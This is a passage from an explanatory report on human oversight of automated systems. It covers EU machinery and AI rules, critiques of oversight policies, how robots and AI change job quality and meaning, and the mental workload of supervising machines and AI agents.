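The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and covers machines such as industrial robots. It mainly addresses manufacturers, who must avoid designs in which the machine sets the pace of work or somebody has to concentrate on monitoring for long periods. This goes further than the AI Act, which requires that overseers remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on a machine but does not oblige providers to avoid creating a tedious job.

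Machines that act autonomously and change their own behaviour must stay within their defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Where relevant, the machines must also communicate to operators what they are going to do and why, in a way the operators can understand.

Autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless vehicles in a warehouse, must have a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and alerts them to present or impending danger. The supervisor must be able to stop the machine or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not run while the function is off. These rules support the supervisor's knowledge and causal power. They do not limit how many machines one person may supervise, although a complete view of each of 15 robots may be more than anyone can follow.

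The 2026 amendments removed machinery from the AI Act's main high-risk rules to avoid overlap. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. According to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, harmonised standards on AI under that regulation are not yet available, but its basic safety requirements apply in full.

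The European Union's amending regulation lists Article 14 of the AI Act among the provisions the Commission must carry over, but not Article 26. A robot's manufacturer will therefore have to make effective oversight possible, but these rules will not require the factory that buys the robot to appoint a competent overseer with enough authority. Factories still have duties under general workplace safety law, which was not written with AI in mind.

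### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

Oversight rules could do harm if they make people comfortable with systems that nobody should use. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws and policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen stressed human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies therefore give false reassurance and shift blame to frontline staff.

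A good deal of evidence supports the first part. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and in several places they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's advice, a popular remedy, sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. But Green also cites a study of child welfare workers in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

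A Wisconsin court case shows how human oversight can give false reassurance. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it can never change a sentence, and that it has to be good enough to rely on if it can. Requiring judges to use their discretion does not make the score useful or reliable.

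The shift of blame is clearest in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the technology blamed its users, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective may well have been careless, but police leaders had chosen to use such a system.

In these cases, officials used human oversight to defend an algorithm, but the cases do not show that the officials would have rejected the algorithm without an oversight rule. They might have used it with no human check. Green's objection is therefore strongest where a law or court makes human involvement a condition for using a system, as the Wisconsin court did. The EU's data protection law has a similar weakness. Its main restriction covers only decisions "based solely" on automated processing, so an agency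 may try to escape it by having somebody rubber-stamp each decision.

The AI Act is less open to this objection, because providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks and meet requirements for accuracy and robustness. They can't make up for an inaccurate system by adding human oversight. The Act also bans some uses, which answers part of Green's complaint that even perfect oversight cannot make an unjust system acceptable. But Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do and doesn't require providers to show that real overseers catch errors. A technical standard could fill this gap by requiring tests with known errors.

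Green would go further and require a public agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. The agency would have to include experiments on how people work with the algorithm, then get approval from the public or an elected body. This would put responsibility on the leaders who choose the system. It would also be slow, and the agency would need evidence about the algorithm but not about the officials it would assist, whose unaided decisions may be worse. The agency could reduce that problem by also testing the officials' unaided decisions in the same experiment.

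The Machinery Regulation addresses the objection differently, by ranking safety measures. Manufacturers must first remove or reduce hazards through design, then add protective devices such as guards, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. A manufacturer that could have built a safer robot therefore cannot rely on an attentive operator instead.

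## Autonomy, skill and meaning in the operator's job

The Machinery Regulation limits machine-set pace and prolonged monitoring for safety, but both also affect how good a job is for the person doing it. Researchers call this quality of work, or job quality. It includes how much people decide for themselves, how much they use their skills, whether the work seems worthwhile, what it demands of them and how much contact they have with others.

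### What makes a job good

Suppose a control room operator works nights alone. The pay is good, the operator's home life is happy, and the quiet nights are a relief after a worse job. But the operator uses few of the skills learned in training, decides almost nothing and talks to nobody until morning. Job satisfaction, which *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction* defines as workers' own assessment of their well-being at work, is high, as are pay and general well-being, but the quality of the work is poor in most respects.

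Some definitions of job quality include pay. The *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* (2026), from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working life, divides job quality into seven dimensions: pay, career prospects, working hours, work intensity, the use of skill and discretion, the social environment, and the physical environment. Including pay makes sense for comparing whole jobs, but it is better to keep it separate when studying how machines change work, because a pay rise can compensate an operator for dull work without making the work less dull.

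Researchers mostly measure job quality by asking workers about particular features of their jobs. For example, *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) measures job autonomy by whether people could choose or change the order of their tasks, their methods and their speed. The answers probably depend less on mood than satisfaction ratings do, though people may still judge their freedom by what they are used to. These questions leave out control over when and where to work, which *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond* (Parker and Grote, 2020) treats as a second type of autonomy. An operator might be free to swap shifts but have no control over the order, method or speed of the work.

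### Two models of good and bad jobs

In 1979 Robert Karasek proposed that strain at work depends on two things, the demands of the job and the worker's control over it. Control here means being able to make decisions and use one's skills. The model gives four kinds of job, and operators can have any of them:

| | Little control | Much control |
|---|---|---|
| High demands | High strain: a remote assistant answers a stream of requests in a fixed order | Active: a plant operator runs a difficult start-up and decides how to do it |
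| Low demands | Passive: an operator watches a line whose settings only an engineer may change | Low strain: an operator sets up a reliable machine and then organises the rest of the shift |

Karasek expected the most strain in jobs with high demands and little control, and the most learning in "active" jobs, where both demands and control are high. Parker and Grote's explanation is that autonomy lets people manage the demands on them. For example, an operator who is allowed to slow the line can deal with a jam before the next one occurs.

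In later research, workers with high demands tend to be worse off, and so do workers with little control, but the evidence that control reduces the effect of those demands is less consistent. If an employer gives operators more freedom to make up for a heavier workload, they may welcome the freedom, but it may not make the workload any less harmful.

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, is about motivation more than strain. It holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness. Competence is the feeling of being able to do something that takes skill. Nikolova and colleagues explain that a task that is too easy makes people feel that anyone could have done it, while one that is too hard makes them doubt their own contribution. Relatedness is feeling supported and appreciated by others.

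The two models can lead to different conclusions about the same job. An operator with interesting problems, plenty of discretion and friendly colleagues has everything self-determination theory requires. If that operator also deals with alarms all day and never gets a break, Karasek's model still predicts a risk of strain.

Meaningful work is work that people experience as useful and worthwhile. Neither model includes meaning as a basic component, although Nikolova and colleagues regard autonomy, competence and relatedness as preconditions for it. They cite a study by Hu and Hirsch in which people said they would accept about 37% less pay for a meaningful job. People might accept a smaller cut if a real salary were at stake, but the finding suggests that they value meaning separately from pay.

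### One robot, two jobs

Smids, Nyholm and Berkers (2020), in *Robots in the Workplace*, identify five aspects of meaningful work: pursuing a purpose, social relationships, exercising skills and developing oneself, self-esteem and recognition, and autonomy. They conclude that robots can significantly improve or damage work. Parker and Grote reach a similar conclusion using a slightly different list, which adds feedback and job demands. They argue that the effect depends heavily on work design, or how an organisation divides tasks and decisions.

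Suppose a bottling plant buys a robot to stack crates that an operator used to stack by hand. Managers could organise the new job in either of these ways:

| | Worse job | Better job |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Operator never learns what happens to the pallets | Operator hears about damaged deliveries and changes the stacking to prevent them |
| Relationships | Operator works alone beside a fenced cell | Operator solves problems with the line crew and mechanics |
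| Skill | Operator presses reset and calls a specialist if that fails | Operator learns to diagnose faults and adjust the program |
| Recognition | Managers see only a count of stoppages | Managers know which improvements came from the operator |
| Autonomy | Operator must feed the robot at its own speed | Operator plans the runs and decides when to stop for maintenance |
| Demands | Less lifting, but no pauses | Less lifting, and a store of waiting crates allows pauses |

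The robot and its degree of automation are the same in both columns, and only the managers' choices differ.

Parker and Grote cite evidence that such choices matter in real factories. In a 1990 study, Toby Wall and colleagues compared two ways of running computer-controlled manufacturing machines. Under "specialist control", operators monitored the machines and left problems to specialists, while under "operator control" they dealt with problems themselves. Operator control produced better performance and higher well-being, especially where the machines often needed attention. The choice makes less difference on a machine that almost never stops, because the operator has little to fix.

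A robot can also improve one person's job while making a colleague's worse. Nikolova and colleagues describe Barrett and colleagues' case study of a hospital pharmacy that installed a drug-dispensing robot. The pharmacists received medicines faster and had more time to advise patients, which made their work more interesting. Their assistants, who had known where every medicine belonged, now loaded packets into the robot and followed its instructions on where to put each item. The technicians gained status because the robot often broke down and only they could repair it.

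The robot made the assistants' knowledge of the shelves unnecessary. Some had also learned how to fix the robot, but the hospital did not authorise them to do so. There may have been a good safety reason for this rule, but the hospital could have chosen differently, for example by training and certifying the assistants.

### Robots and meaning across Europe

Case studies show what can happen to a job but not what is typical, so Nikolova and colleagues combined the European Working Conditions Surveys of 2010, 2015 and 2021 with records of industrial robots in 14 industries and 20 countries. They measured how many robots each industry had added per 10,000 workers over four years, and compared this with workers' answers about meaning, autonomy, competence and relatedness. They adjusted for factors including age, education, occupation, working hours and investment in computers.

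A simple comparison could be misleading. If a struggling car industry buys robots and also cuts staff, its workers may find their jobs worse because of the cuts. Nikolova and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects how many robots an industry buys but should not affect its workers in any other way. They chose robot adoption in the same industry in the other countries. For Spanish car workers, they predicted robot growth in Spain's car industry from robot growth in car industries elsewhere, and used only the predicted part. A crisis confined to Spanish car makers should have little effect on that prediction.

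The method fails if something else changes an industry everywhere at once. For example, foreign competition might lead car makers across Europe both to buy robots and to put more pressure on staff. Nikolova and colleagues controlled for how easily an industry's work could move abroad and for shocks to each country in each year. The results for meaning and autonomy largely held, but those for competence and relatedness were less reliable.

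They scored each of the four outcomes on an index with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. These are the estimated effects of doubling "robotization", their measure of the growth in robots:

| | Change in score | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | −0.9% | −0.045 |
| Autonomy | −1.0% | −0.05 |
| Competence | −0.6% | −0.03 |
| Relatedness | −0.3% | −0.015 |

The percentages are hard to interpret by themselves because the average of 50 is arbitrary. If the researchers had set it at 100 and kept the same standard deviation, the same loss of meaning would be about 0.45%. The effects in the last column don't depend on that average, and they are very small. By comparison, partial automation increased the time drivers spent looking away from the road by about half a standard deviation, ten times the effect on autonomy here.

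Nikolova and colleagues argue that the effects add up as robots spread. In 2020 the food industry had 74 robots per 10,000 workers and the car industry had 629. They estimate that if the food industry reached the car industry's level, its workers' scores would fall by 6.8% for meaning and 7.5% for autonomy.

These estimates are probably too high because they multiply the effect of a 100% increase by 7.5, which assumes that every added robot reduces meaning by the same amount. The statistical model uses roughly the logarithm of robot growth, so each doubling has the same effect. Going from 74 to 629 takes about three doublings, so the loss of meaning would be about 2.8%, or 0.14 standard deviations. Even this lower figure is only a rough guide, because the example compares the number of robots in use, whereas the model measures how many an industry has added.

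The loss of meaning was similar for people with different skills and tasks, but the loss of autonomy occurred entirely among workers with repetitive tasks, and working with computers fully offset it. Brookings' *Robots make your work less meaningful* describes the computer users as people who probably control, program or oversee the robots. If so, the operators kept their autonomy while the workers around them lost it. But this is a guess, because many people in a car company use computers without going near a robot.

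In the 2021 survey, by contrast, robots appeared to increase autonomy. Workers may have adapted by then. The sample had also changed, because interviewers worked by telephone during the pandemic and reached more graduates, who made up 54% of respondents instead of about 30%.

### What an industry average can hide

The surveys did not record whether respondents worked with robots. Even the car industry had only about one robot for every 16 workers, so many of its employees may rarely have dealt with one.

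Suppose one worker in ten operates a robot, and the average autonomy score in the industry falls by half a point. The operators may each have lost five points while everyone else's score stayed the same, or they may each have gained five points while everyone else lost about 1.1. A union or employer would need to help the operators in the first case and the other workers in the second.

The surveys also interviewed different people each time and included only those who still had jobs, so workers replaced by robots would not appear in the results. People who disliked the new work and left for another industry would be counted in that industry instead, which could make the effect look smaller than it was.

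*Job well robotized* looks more closely at individual workers, distinguishing them by whether and how extensively they work with robots. It links higher satisfaction and meaning mostly to how varied people find their tasks. This fits the pharmacy case, where the pharmacists' work became more varied and the assistants' less varied. After installing a robot, employers could therefore check how many different tasks each person still does.

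### Safer work and other gains

Robots improve some jobs by taking over lifting and work near heat, fumes or blades. Nikolova and colleagues review a study by Gihleb and colleagues, which found that as robots spread, workplace injuries fell in the United States, while in Germany work became less physically intense and fewer people had disabilities. In another American study, Gunadi and Ryu found that fewer low-skilled workers reported poor health or left a job because of it.

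The effect of robots on mental health is more disputed. Gihleb and colleagues found that mental health worsened in the United States, where deaths related to drugs and alcohol also rose, but found no effect in Germany. Abeliansky and Beulmann used the same German survey and found that it worsened there, especially among men and people with routine tasks, because they feared for their jobs. One team measured exposure to robots by the worker's original occupation and the other by industry, which may explain part of the disagreement.

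These findings can all be true of the same factory. A welder who no longer breathes fumes has a safer job but may still worry about losing it to the next robot. Schwabe and Castellacci found that about 40% of workers in Norway feared that a smart machine would take over their tasks, and that this fear lowered their job satisfaction. A guarantee of retraining might ease that fear in a way that better ventilation would not.

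### Job quality among people who use AI

The official European evidence on AI is recent and mostly descriptive. For its 2024 survey, Eurofound interviewed 36,644 people in 35 countries. According to Eurofound's *New technologies reshaping work, not destroying jobs*, 12% of EU workers used generative AI and 3% used collaborative robots, which work alongside people. AI users had fewer monotonous tasks and were more likely to assess the quality of their own work, particularly if they were professionals or managers.

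This does not show that AI made its users' jobs more varied. Professionals had more varied work than most people before generative AI existed, and they are also more likely to use it. A survey that followed the same people before and after they started using AI would be more informative.

*Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, by Giuntella, König and Stella, uses German data from 2000 to 2020 to compare people in occupations more and less exposed to AI. The two groups followed similar trends before AI became widely available. Afterwards, the more exposed group showed no sizeable decline in well-being or mental health. Its physical health improved slightly, possibly because the work became less physical.

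But Naked Capitalism's *AI and Workers' Wellbeing* (2025) reports a modest decline in life and job satisfaction when it looks at people who said they used AI at work, instead of people in exposed occupations. This second comparison is closer to actual use, but it is also more open to bias, since employers may introduce AI first in departments that are already under pressure. We can learn little about AI agents from either result, because the main data end two years before ChatGPT came out.

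Newer surveys have mixed results. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a study of more than 8,000 EU employees, links slightly lower well-being with exposure to AI, automated tracking and the allocation of work by algorithms. In the United States, *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* reports that people who use AI for more tasks have slightly higher life satisfaction, by about 0.11 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of use.

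The results may differ because the studies counted different things as AI. An American who asks a chatbot to draft a letter chooses when to use it, while a European whose shifts and targets come from an algorithm has no such choice. Both studies also measured mainly how people's lives were going, which depends on much besides work, so they are weak evidence that AI makes jobs themselves better or worse.

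### Which tasks people want to keep

Whether AI improves a job depends partly on which tasks it takes over. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well from their own jobs. The researchers counted a task as exposed to AI if it scored in the top quarter of an index based on patents. Workers associated the exposed tasks more with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with personal contact and attention to people's feelings.

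This contradicts the common idea that machines take the drudgery and leave people the interesting work. An analyst might lose the time spent working out new approaches to problems and keep the meetings. But exposure means only that AI could plausibly do a task or speed it up, and the study did not observe anyone losing a task they enjoyed. If AI speeds up the work, an analyst who can test three ideas in the time one used to take might enjoy it more.

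Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) used the same workers and tasks in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* to study which tasks people would like to hand over to AI. They scored how pointless each task felt, using statements such as "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change". Workers' desire for AI to do a task completely rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation increase in pointlessness. The tasks that seemed pointless included processing loan applications but not planning fundraising events.

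Workers also thought AI would need less human help with the pointless tasks. Ghia and colleagues conclude that these tasks are natural candidates for AI agents, because workers want them automated and think this is feasible. But the patent index suggests that AI may also be able to do many of the tasks workers enjoy. Employers deciding what to automate will usually care more about cost than about which tasks workers find pointless.

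This scale can undervalue supervisors' work. An operator who watches a very reliable machine could truthfully say on most days that nothing important would change if they stopped. The task would then score as pointless and as a good candidate for automation, even if the operator prevents an explosion once in ten years. Ghia and colleagues recognise that a task can feel pointless and still serve an important purpose, such as compliance or accountability. They suggest using workers' ratings alongside other criteria.

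### When AI decides and a person explains

Studies of tasks also leave out what happens when AI changes who makes a decision. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people who had used an AI system at work for at least three months. They found that AI had three roles:

- As an assistant, it advised doctors, who made the final decision. The doctors needed to be able to check its advice.
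- As an arbiter, it approved or refused loans, and bank staff told the customers. They needed reasons they could pass on, and alternatives to offer.
- As a manager, it set schedules or made recommendations that people were expected to follow. They needed ways to examine and challenge its decisions over time.

People who ask for an explanation want different things from it. A radiologist may want to know which part of a scan caused an alert, while a banker needs to tell a disappointed customer what would change the result. A restaurant worker who keeps getting Sunday shifts gains little from learning why they were given one particular shift.

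Lee and colleagues describe a mismatch in which authority moves to the AI while workers remain accountable for the outcome. This resembles a moral crumple zone, but it can make a job worse even if nothing goes wrong and nobody takes the blame. A banker who spends the day defending decisions they could not influence has high demands and little control, the combination Karasek calls a high-strain job.

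The sample is small, and each role came from a different kind of work. All the assistants were in healthcare and all the arbiters in banking, so some of the differences may reflect the standing of doctors and bank staff rather than the AI's role. The systems also included scheduling and loan software that would not usually count as AI agents. Researchers could separate the effect of the role from that of the profession by following one group of workers as their employer gives the same system more authority.

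### Expectations and experience

Much of what researchers know about AI and meaningful work comes from asking people to imagine working with AI. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, interviewed 24 people about their current jobs and then asked them to imagine working with an AI of their choice. Those in IT and healthcare expected better working hours but less social prestige, because others might assume AI did most of their work. Waiters, bartenders and other service workers expected no improvement in hours but thought working with AI would raise their status.

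These answers show what people hope for and fear, but they are poor predictions. The interviews took place in early 2024, and only two of the eight service workers had tried ChatGPT. The eight people in IT used AI every day, but mostly as a tool that responded to prompts, not as an agent that worked unsupervised for an hour.

People can struggle to foresee how automation will change their experience of a job. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study by Waardenburg of a company that automated simple customer service requests. The employees had more time to support upset customers, which made their work more meaningful. But the easy requests had given them a chance to recover, and without those "take-a-breather" tasks the job became psychologically heavy. If they had been asked beforehand which tasks to automate, they might well have chosen the simple ones.

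This is a reason to treat Ghia and colleagues' findings as a starting point. An employer could automate the tasks people want to lose, ask them again after three months, and give some tasks back if the remaining work has become too intense.

### Who decides what fills the freed time

People who welcome automation often say that it frees workers for better work. This is true only if the machine takes over tasks that are worse than those that remain, the worker keeps the time it saves, there is something better to do with that time, and the worker has the training and permission to do it.

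Suppose four operators each run one packing line and spend half of an eight-hour shift stacking crates and the other half watching the line. A robot takes over the stacking, which saves 16 hours of work a day. If the plant keeps all four operators, each has four hours for maintenance, training or improving the process. If it keeps two and gives each of them two lines, they spend the entire shift watching. The robot saves the same 16 hours in both cases, but in the second, the remaining operators lose the only physical activity in their day and get no time for other work in return.

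At 30 euros an hour, those 16 hours are worth 480 euros a day to the plant. An employer under pressure to cut costs will keep all four operators only if their new work is worth about that much. It sometimes is, as the better performance under operator control suggests, but the gains from maintenance and training take time to appear, unlike the immediate saving in wages.

Eurofound's *Four decades of data reveal a European workforce transformed beyond recognition* reports that 30% of workers in the European survey say technology has removed some of their tasks, and over 40% say it has added some. Eurofound concludes that work is intensifying. That is plausible, and Antón and colleagues had earlier found that more robots in a region were associated with more intense work. But learning to program a robot and filling in a form about its stoppages both count as added tasks, and a count of tasks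 doesn't show how long they take or whether people like them.

Parker and Grote point out that highly skilled workers are more likely to benefit because they are harder to replace and can demand better conditions. In the pharmacy, the people with the most authority got to talk with patients. Parker and Grote add that management's beliefs, existing practices and local choices also shape the result.

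They describe a hospital where a surgical robot had left the nurses with little to do except lay out instruments and clean up. A frustrated junior doctor asked a senior nurse to assist at the operating table so that he could work at the robot's console. The nurse became very good at it and argued for giving nurses more such tasks. Other nurses' jobs then grew too, and junior doctors could sit beside the surgeon and learn. Nobody had planned this change, although the nurses had had the time and ability from the start.

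A hospital or factory could make such changes less dependent on luck by asking operators, before buying a machine, what they would do with the time it saves. Nikolova and colleagues recommend involving works councils and unions for this reason, although they did not test whether it helps. Eurofound reports that 21% of employees have no formal way to express their views at work, so many operators would first need a formal way to be consulted.

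## Workload and mental fatigue in supervising machines

A machine can save people a lot of work and still leave them with a tiring job. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Of these, 83% agreed that agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Half reported both. Both can be true because "workload" can mean the amount of work or its difficulty.

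### What mental workload is

Researchers mostly use "workload" to mean how demanding a task is for the person doing it. Hart and Staveland defined it in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* as the burden on an operator of reaching a particular level of performance. Mental workload is the part of that burden that falls on attention, memory and judgement. It depends on the person as well as the task, so two air traffic controllers can work the same hours and guide the same number of aircraft while one finds it much harder.

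The British government defines stress as a bad reaction to too much pressure or other demands (British Safety Council, *It's the autonomy, stupid*). A surgeon can have a high workload during a difficult operation without being stressed by it. Mental fatigue is tiredness that builds up with effort and can outlast the task, though an operator may recover from it after a good night's sleep. Burnout, which a night's sleep won't cure, is a longer-lasting state of exhaustion and detachment that comes from chronic stress at work.

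The words "particular level of performance" matter for supervisors because, as Hart and Staveland noted, people who feel overloaded may drop tasks, rush or accept a lower standard. A programmer who stops reading an agent's requests will therefore report a lower workload, even though careful supervision is as hard as before. This may be common, since 64% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey often approved at least one type of agent action without close review.

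### The NASA-TLX

One of the most widely used measures of workload is NASA's Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. People rate six aspects of a task from 0 to 100. They then go through all 15 possible pairs of aspects and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose an aspect, from 0 to 5, is its weight:

workload = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

An operator who has spent a quiet night watching an automated production line might answer like this:

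| | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Frustration | 75 | 4 | 300 |
| Mental demand | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Performance (higher means worse) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Time pressure | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 1,000, which gives a workload of about 67. Many researchers leave out the weights and average the six ratings, which would give 47 here. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found conflicting results across studies on which version was more sensitive.

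Hart also thought researchers were a long way from defining a "redline", a score above which workload is too high. People's ratings depend partly on what they were doing just before, and some people never use the ends of the scale. The scores are therefore most useful for comparing similar tasks, preferably done by the same people.

The scale is also a poor measure of exhaustion. According to NASA's manual, the designers dropped a fatigue rating from an earlier version because they found it irrelevant to workload. A supervisor could rate every hour of a ten-hour shift as moderately demanding and still be worn out by the end.

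### Why a quiet shift can be tiring

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, reviewed evidence that watching a machine is demanding, although many people assume it is easy because there is so little to do. People rated the workload of vigilance tasks as high, and higher still when the tasks were more demanding. They also felt more distressed and less engaged afterwards. Ultrasound measurements of blood flow in the brain showed changes linked to the vigilance decrement. Warm and colleagues concluded that watching uses up a limited supply of attention.

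An earlier paper, *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003), tested the rival idea that observers miss signals because they stop making an effort. Sixty-four students inspected pictures of parts for 50 minutes. A picture appeared every three seconds, and one in twenty showed a damaged part. Half the students pressed a key for each damaged part. The others pressed it for each good part, a routine that other researchers had designed to make people respond mindlessly. Mindless responding should have made the task feel easier, but both groups rated their workload almost identically, near the upper end of the scale, and were about equally distressed.

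This is good evidence that the students were trying, but it doesn't show that watching is harder than active work. Other students, who sorted playing cards, reported much less workload and distress, but they worked for only four minutes. Grier and colleagues included them only to check that the questionnaires could detect a difference. The students who kept watch also sat alone in a small soundproof chamber without their wristwatches, which is probably more unpleasant than sitting in most control rooms.

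Researchers still disagree about why performance declines. Helton and Russell (2015) contrast "overload" theories, in which watching depletes particular mental resources, with "underload" theories, in which boredom causes the decline. Both could be partly right, because it takes effort to keep one's mind on something dull. The dispute matters to employers because an extra task might help a bored operator but would make things worse for a depleted one.

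Automation can also concentrate the work into short peaks. Suppose an operator who runs a plant by hand has a workload of 50 for an eight-hour shift. After automation, the workload is 30 for seven and a half hours, then 95 for half an hour when the system fails. The average falls to 34, but the last half hour is far harder than any part of the old shift. A manager who cut staff because of the lower average would leave too few people to handle the failure. The estimate of 30 for the quiet hours is also too low if watching is as hard as Warm and colleagues believe.

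### Diaries and wristbands

People can report mental load differently when asked soon after each task than when asked for a general impression. Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Productivity*, had 21 developers at the software company SAP keep a diary for four days in 2025. For each task, they recorded whether they had used generative AI and rated their mental load from 1 to 7. Tasks with AI scored about one point higher than those without, after adjustment for task type and duration. Yet the same developers tended to agree that working with AI took less mental effort.

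Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that recent or memorable moments influence people's general impressions. Another possible explanation is that developers used AI for their harder tasks. The researchers sorted tasks only into development, collaboration and other work, categories too broad to rule this out. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025) supports this explanation. It covers sessions from the same study where the researchers chose the tasks, and developers in those sessions reported a lower workload with AI than without it.

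AI could also make work more intense but shorter. If it replaces two hours of work rated 4 for difficulty with one hour rated 5, the developer may find the day easier even though the task was harder. This fits a study by Vella and Blincoe, cited by Brandebusemeyer and colleagues, in which developers followed over time spent less time writing code and more effort directing and correcting AI, but generally thought it was good for their mental load.

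The SAP developers also wore wristbands that recorded heartbeat, skin conductance and skin temperature. Of eleven measures, only the variability of skin temperature clearly improved predictions of their ratings, and it explained an additional 1.4% of the variation. Employers who want to detect overload in supervisors would probably learn more by asking them what they had been doing than by having them wear wristbands.

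### When saved time becomes more work

A developer whose tasks take half as long can finish early, rest between tasks or do twice as many. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied what happened at a US technology company with about 200 employees. Ye observed people at work for eight months, and the researchers conducted more than 40 interviews. They found work intensification, meaning that people put more effort into the working day, often without being asked.

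Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school that people's work had changed in three ways. People took on tasks that once belonged to someone else. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so work filled what used to be pauses. They kept several tasks going at once, sometimes with multiple agents. Many enjoyed the momentum at the time but felt busier and more stretched when they looked back. Ye warned that the extra output can become the new standard, which pushes people to do even more.

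Months of observation can reveal habits that people would not think to report in a questionnaire. But the observational study covered only one company and did not compare it with a similar company without AI, so growth or competition may have added to the pressure. Managers can also add work directly. One software professional in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) complained that "they're giving me more work to do in less time" because bosses expected AI to speed everything up. Others in that study said AI had made their work easier.

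### The survey of "AI brain fry"

The best-known figures on fatigue from AI come from a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies by researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) defines “brain fry” as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI too much. Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘AI brain fry’ is real*).

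People who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower, according to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*. This may be because handing over a dull task reduces a person's work, while overseeing an agent gives them more decisions to make.

A survey that questions people once can show how common a complaint is and which complaints go together, but not what causes them. Jobs with a lot of AI oversight may already have been more demanding, and tired people may find the same oversight harder. The percentages also depend on how researchers assign numbers to the answers, as in the study of robots and meaningful work.

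The survey also found that 14% of AI users had experienced "brain fry". According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, the question was whether they had ever had mental fatigue that results from excessive use or oversight of AI. People had to identify the cause of their own fatigue to answer yes. A single brief episode also counted the same as prolonged fatigue, so the figure does not measure the share of workers whom AI is currently exhausting.

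BCG advises companies on adopting AI, so it could profit from the finding that companies need to redesign jobs and train staff. Independent studies would therefore be useful, though BCG's study shouldn't be dismissed. Wu and colleagues, who work at universities, also found that many people consider supervising agents demanding.

### Control rooms, remote assistance and offices

The work that tires supervisors differs from job to job. A control room operator may watch for hours for something that rarely happens, which is close to what vigilance experiments test. Programmers who supervise agents spend much of their time judging work done by other people or by machines. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of developers rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding, a higher share than for any other activity. This was difficult before agents existed,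 so agents may not cause all of the load. But 69% of the developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

Remote assistants for driverless cars have to answer short requests whose timing they don't control. On a normal day they may have pauses between requests, but a power cut can end those pauses within minutes. A programmer can usually let an agent wait, but a car that gets no answer may block a road, and a chemical reaction continues even if the operator isn't ready.

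Office workers also have less protection against long hours. Operators and remote assistants who work shifts can hand over to a colleague and go home, but someone with an agent on a laptop can start another task at ten in the evening. In a control room, the main danger may therefore be a sudden peak in workload after hours of watching, while in an office it may be too little time to recover. This comparison is an inference from how the jobs work, since none of these studies measured fatigue in all three groups.

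### Which remedies researchers have tested

Rest breaks have the best support. In Mackworth's wartime experiments, a half-hour break fully restored people's ability to detect signals. That result concerns accuracy within a session, not tiredness over a working week. Ranganathan and Ye recommend short pauses before major decisions and handling non-urgent AI output in batches. These proposals are sensible, but the company they observed had not adopted them.

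The BCG researchers recommend limiting how many agents a person uses at once. In their survey, self-reported productivity was highest among people with three AI tools and lower among those with four or more. But people with more tools may have more complicated jobs, and the number of tools doesn't show how many agents someone uses, since a programmer can run ten with a single tool. The drone experiment by Xu and colleagues came closer to testing the recommendation because the same pilots supervised fleets of different sizes. They rated their workload higher with larger fleets, but the missions were too short to show whether a smaller fleet would leave pilots less tired after a full shift.

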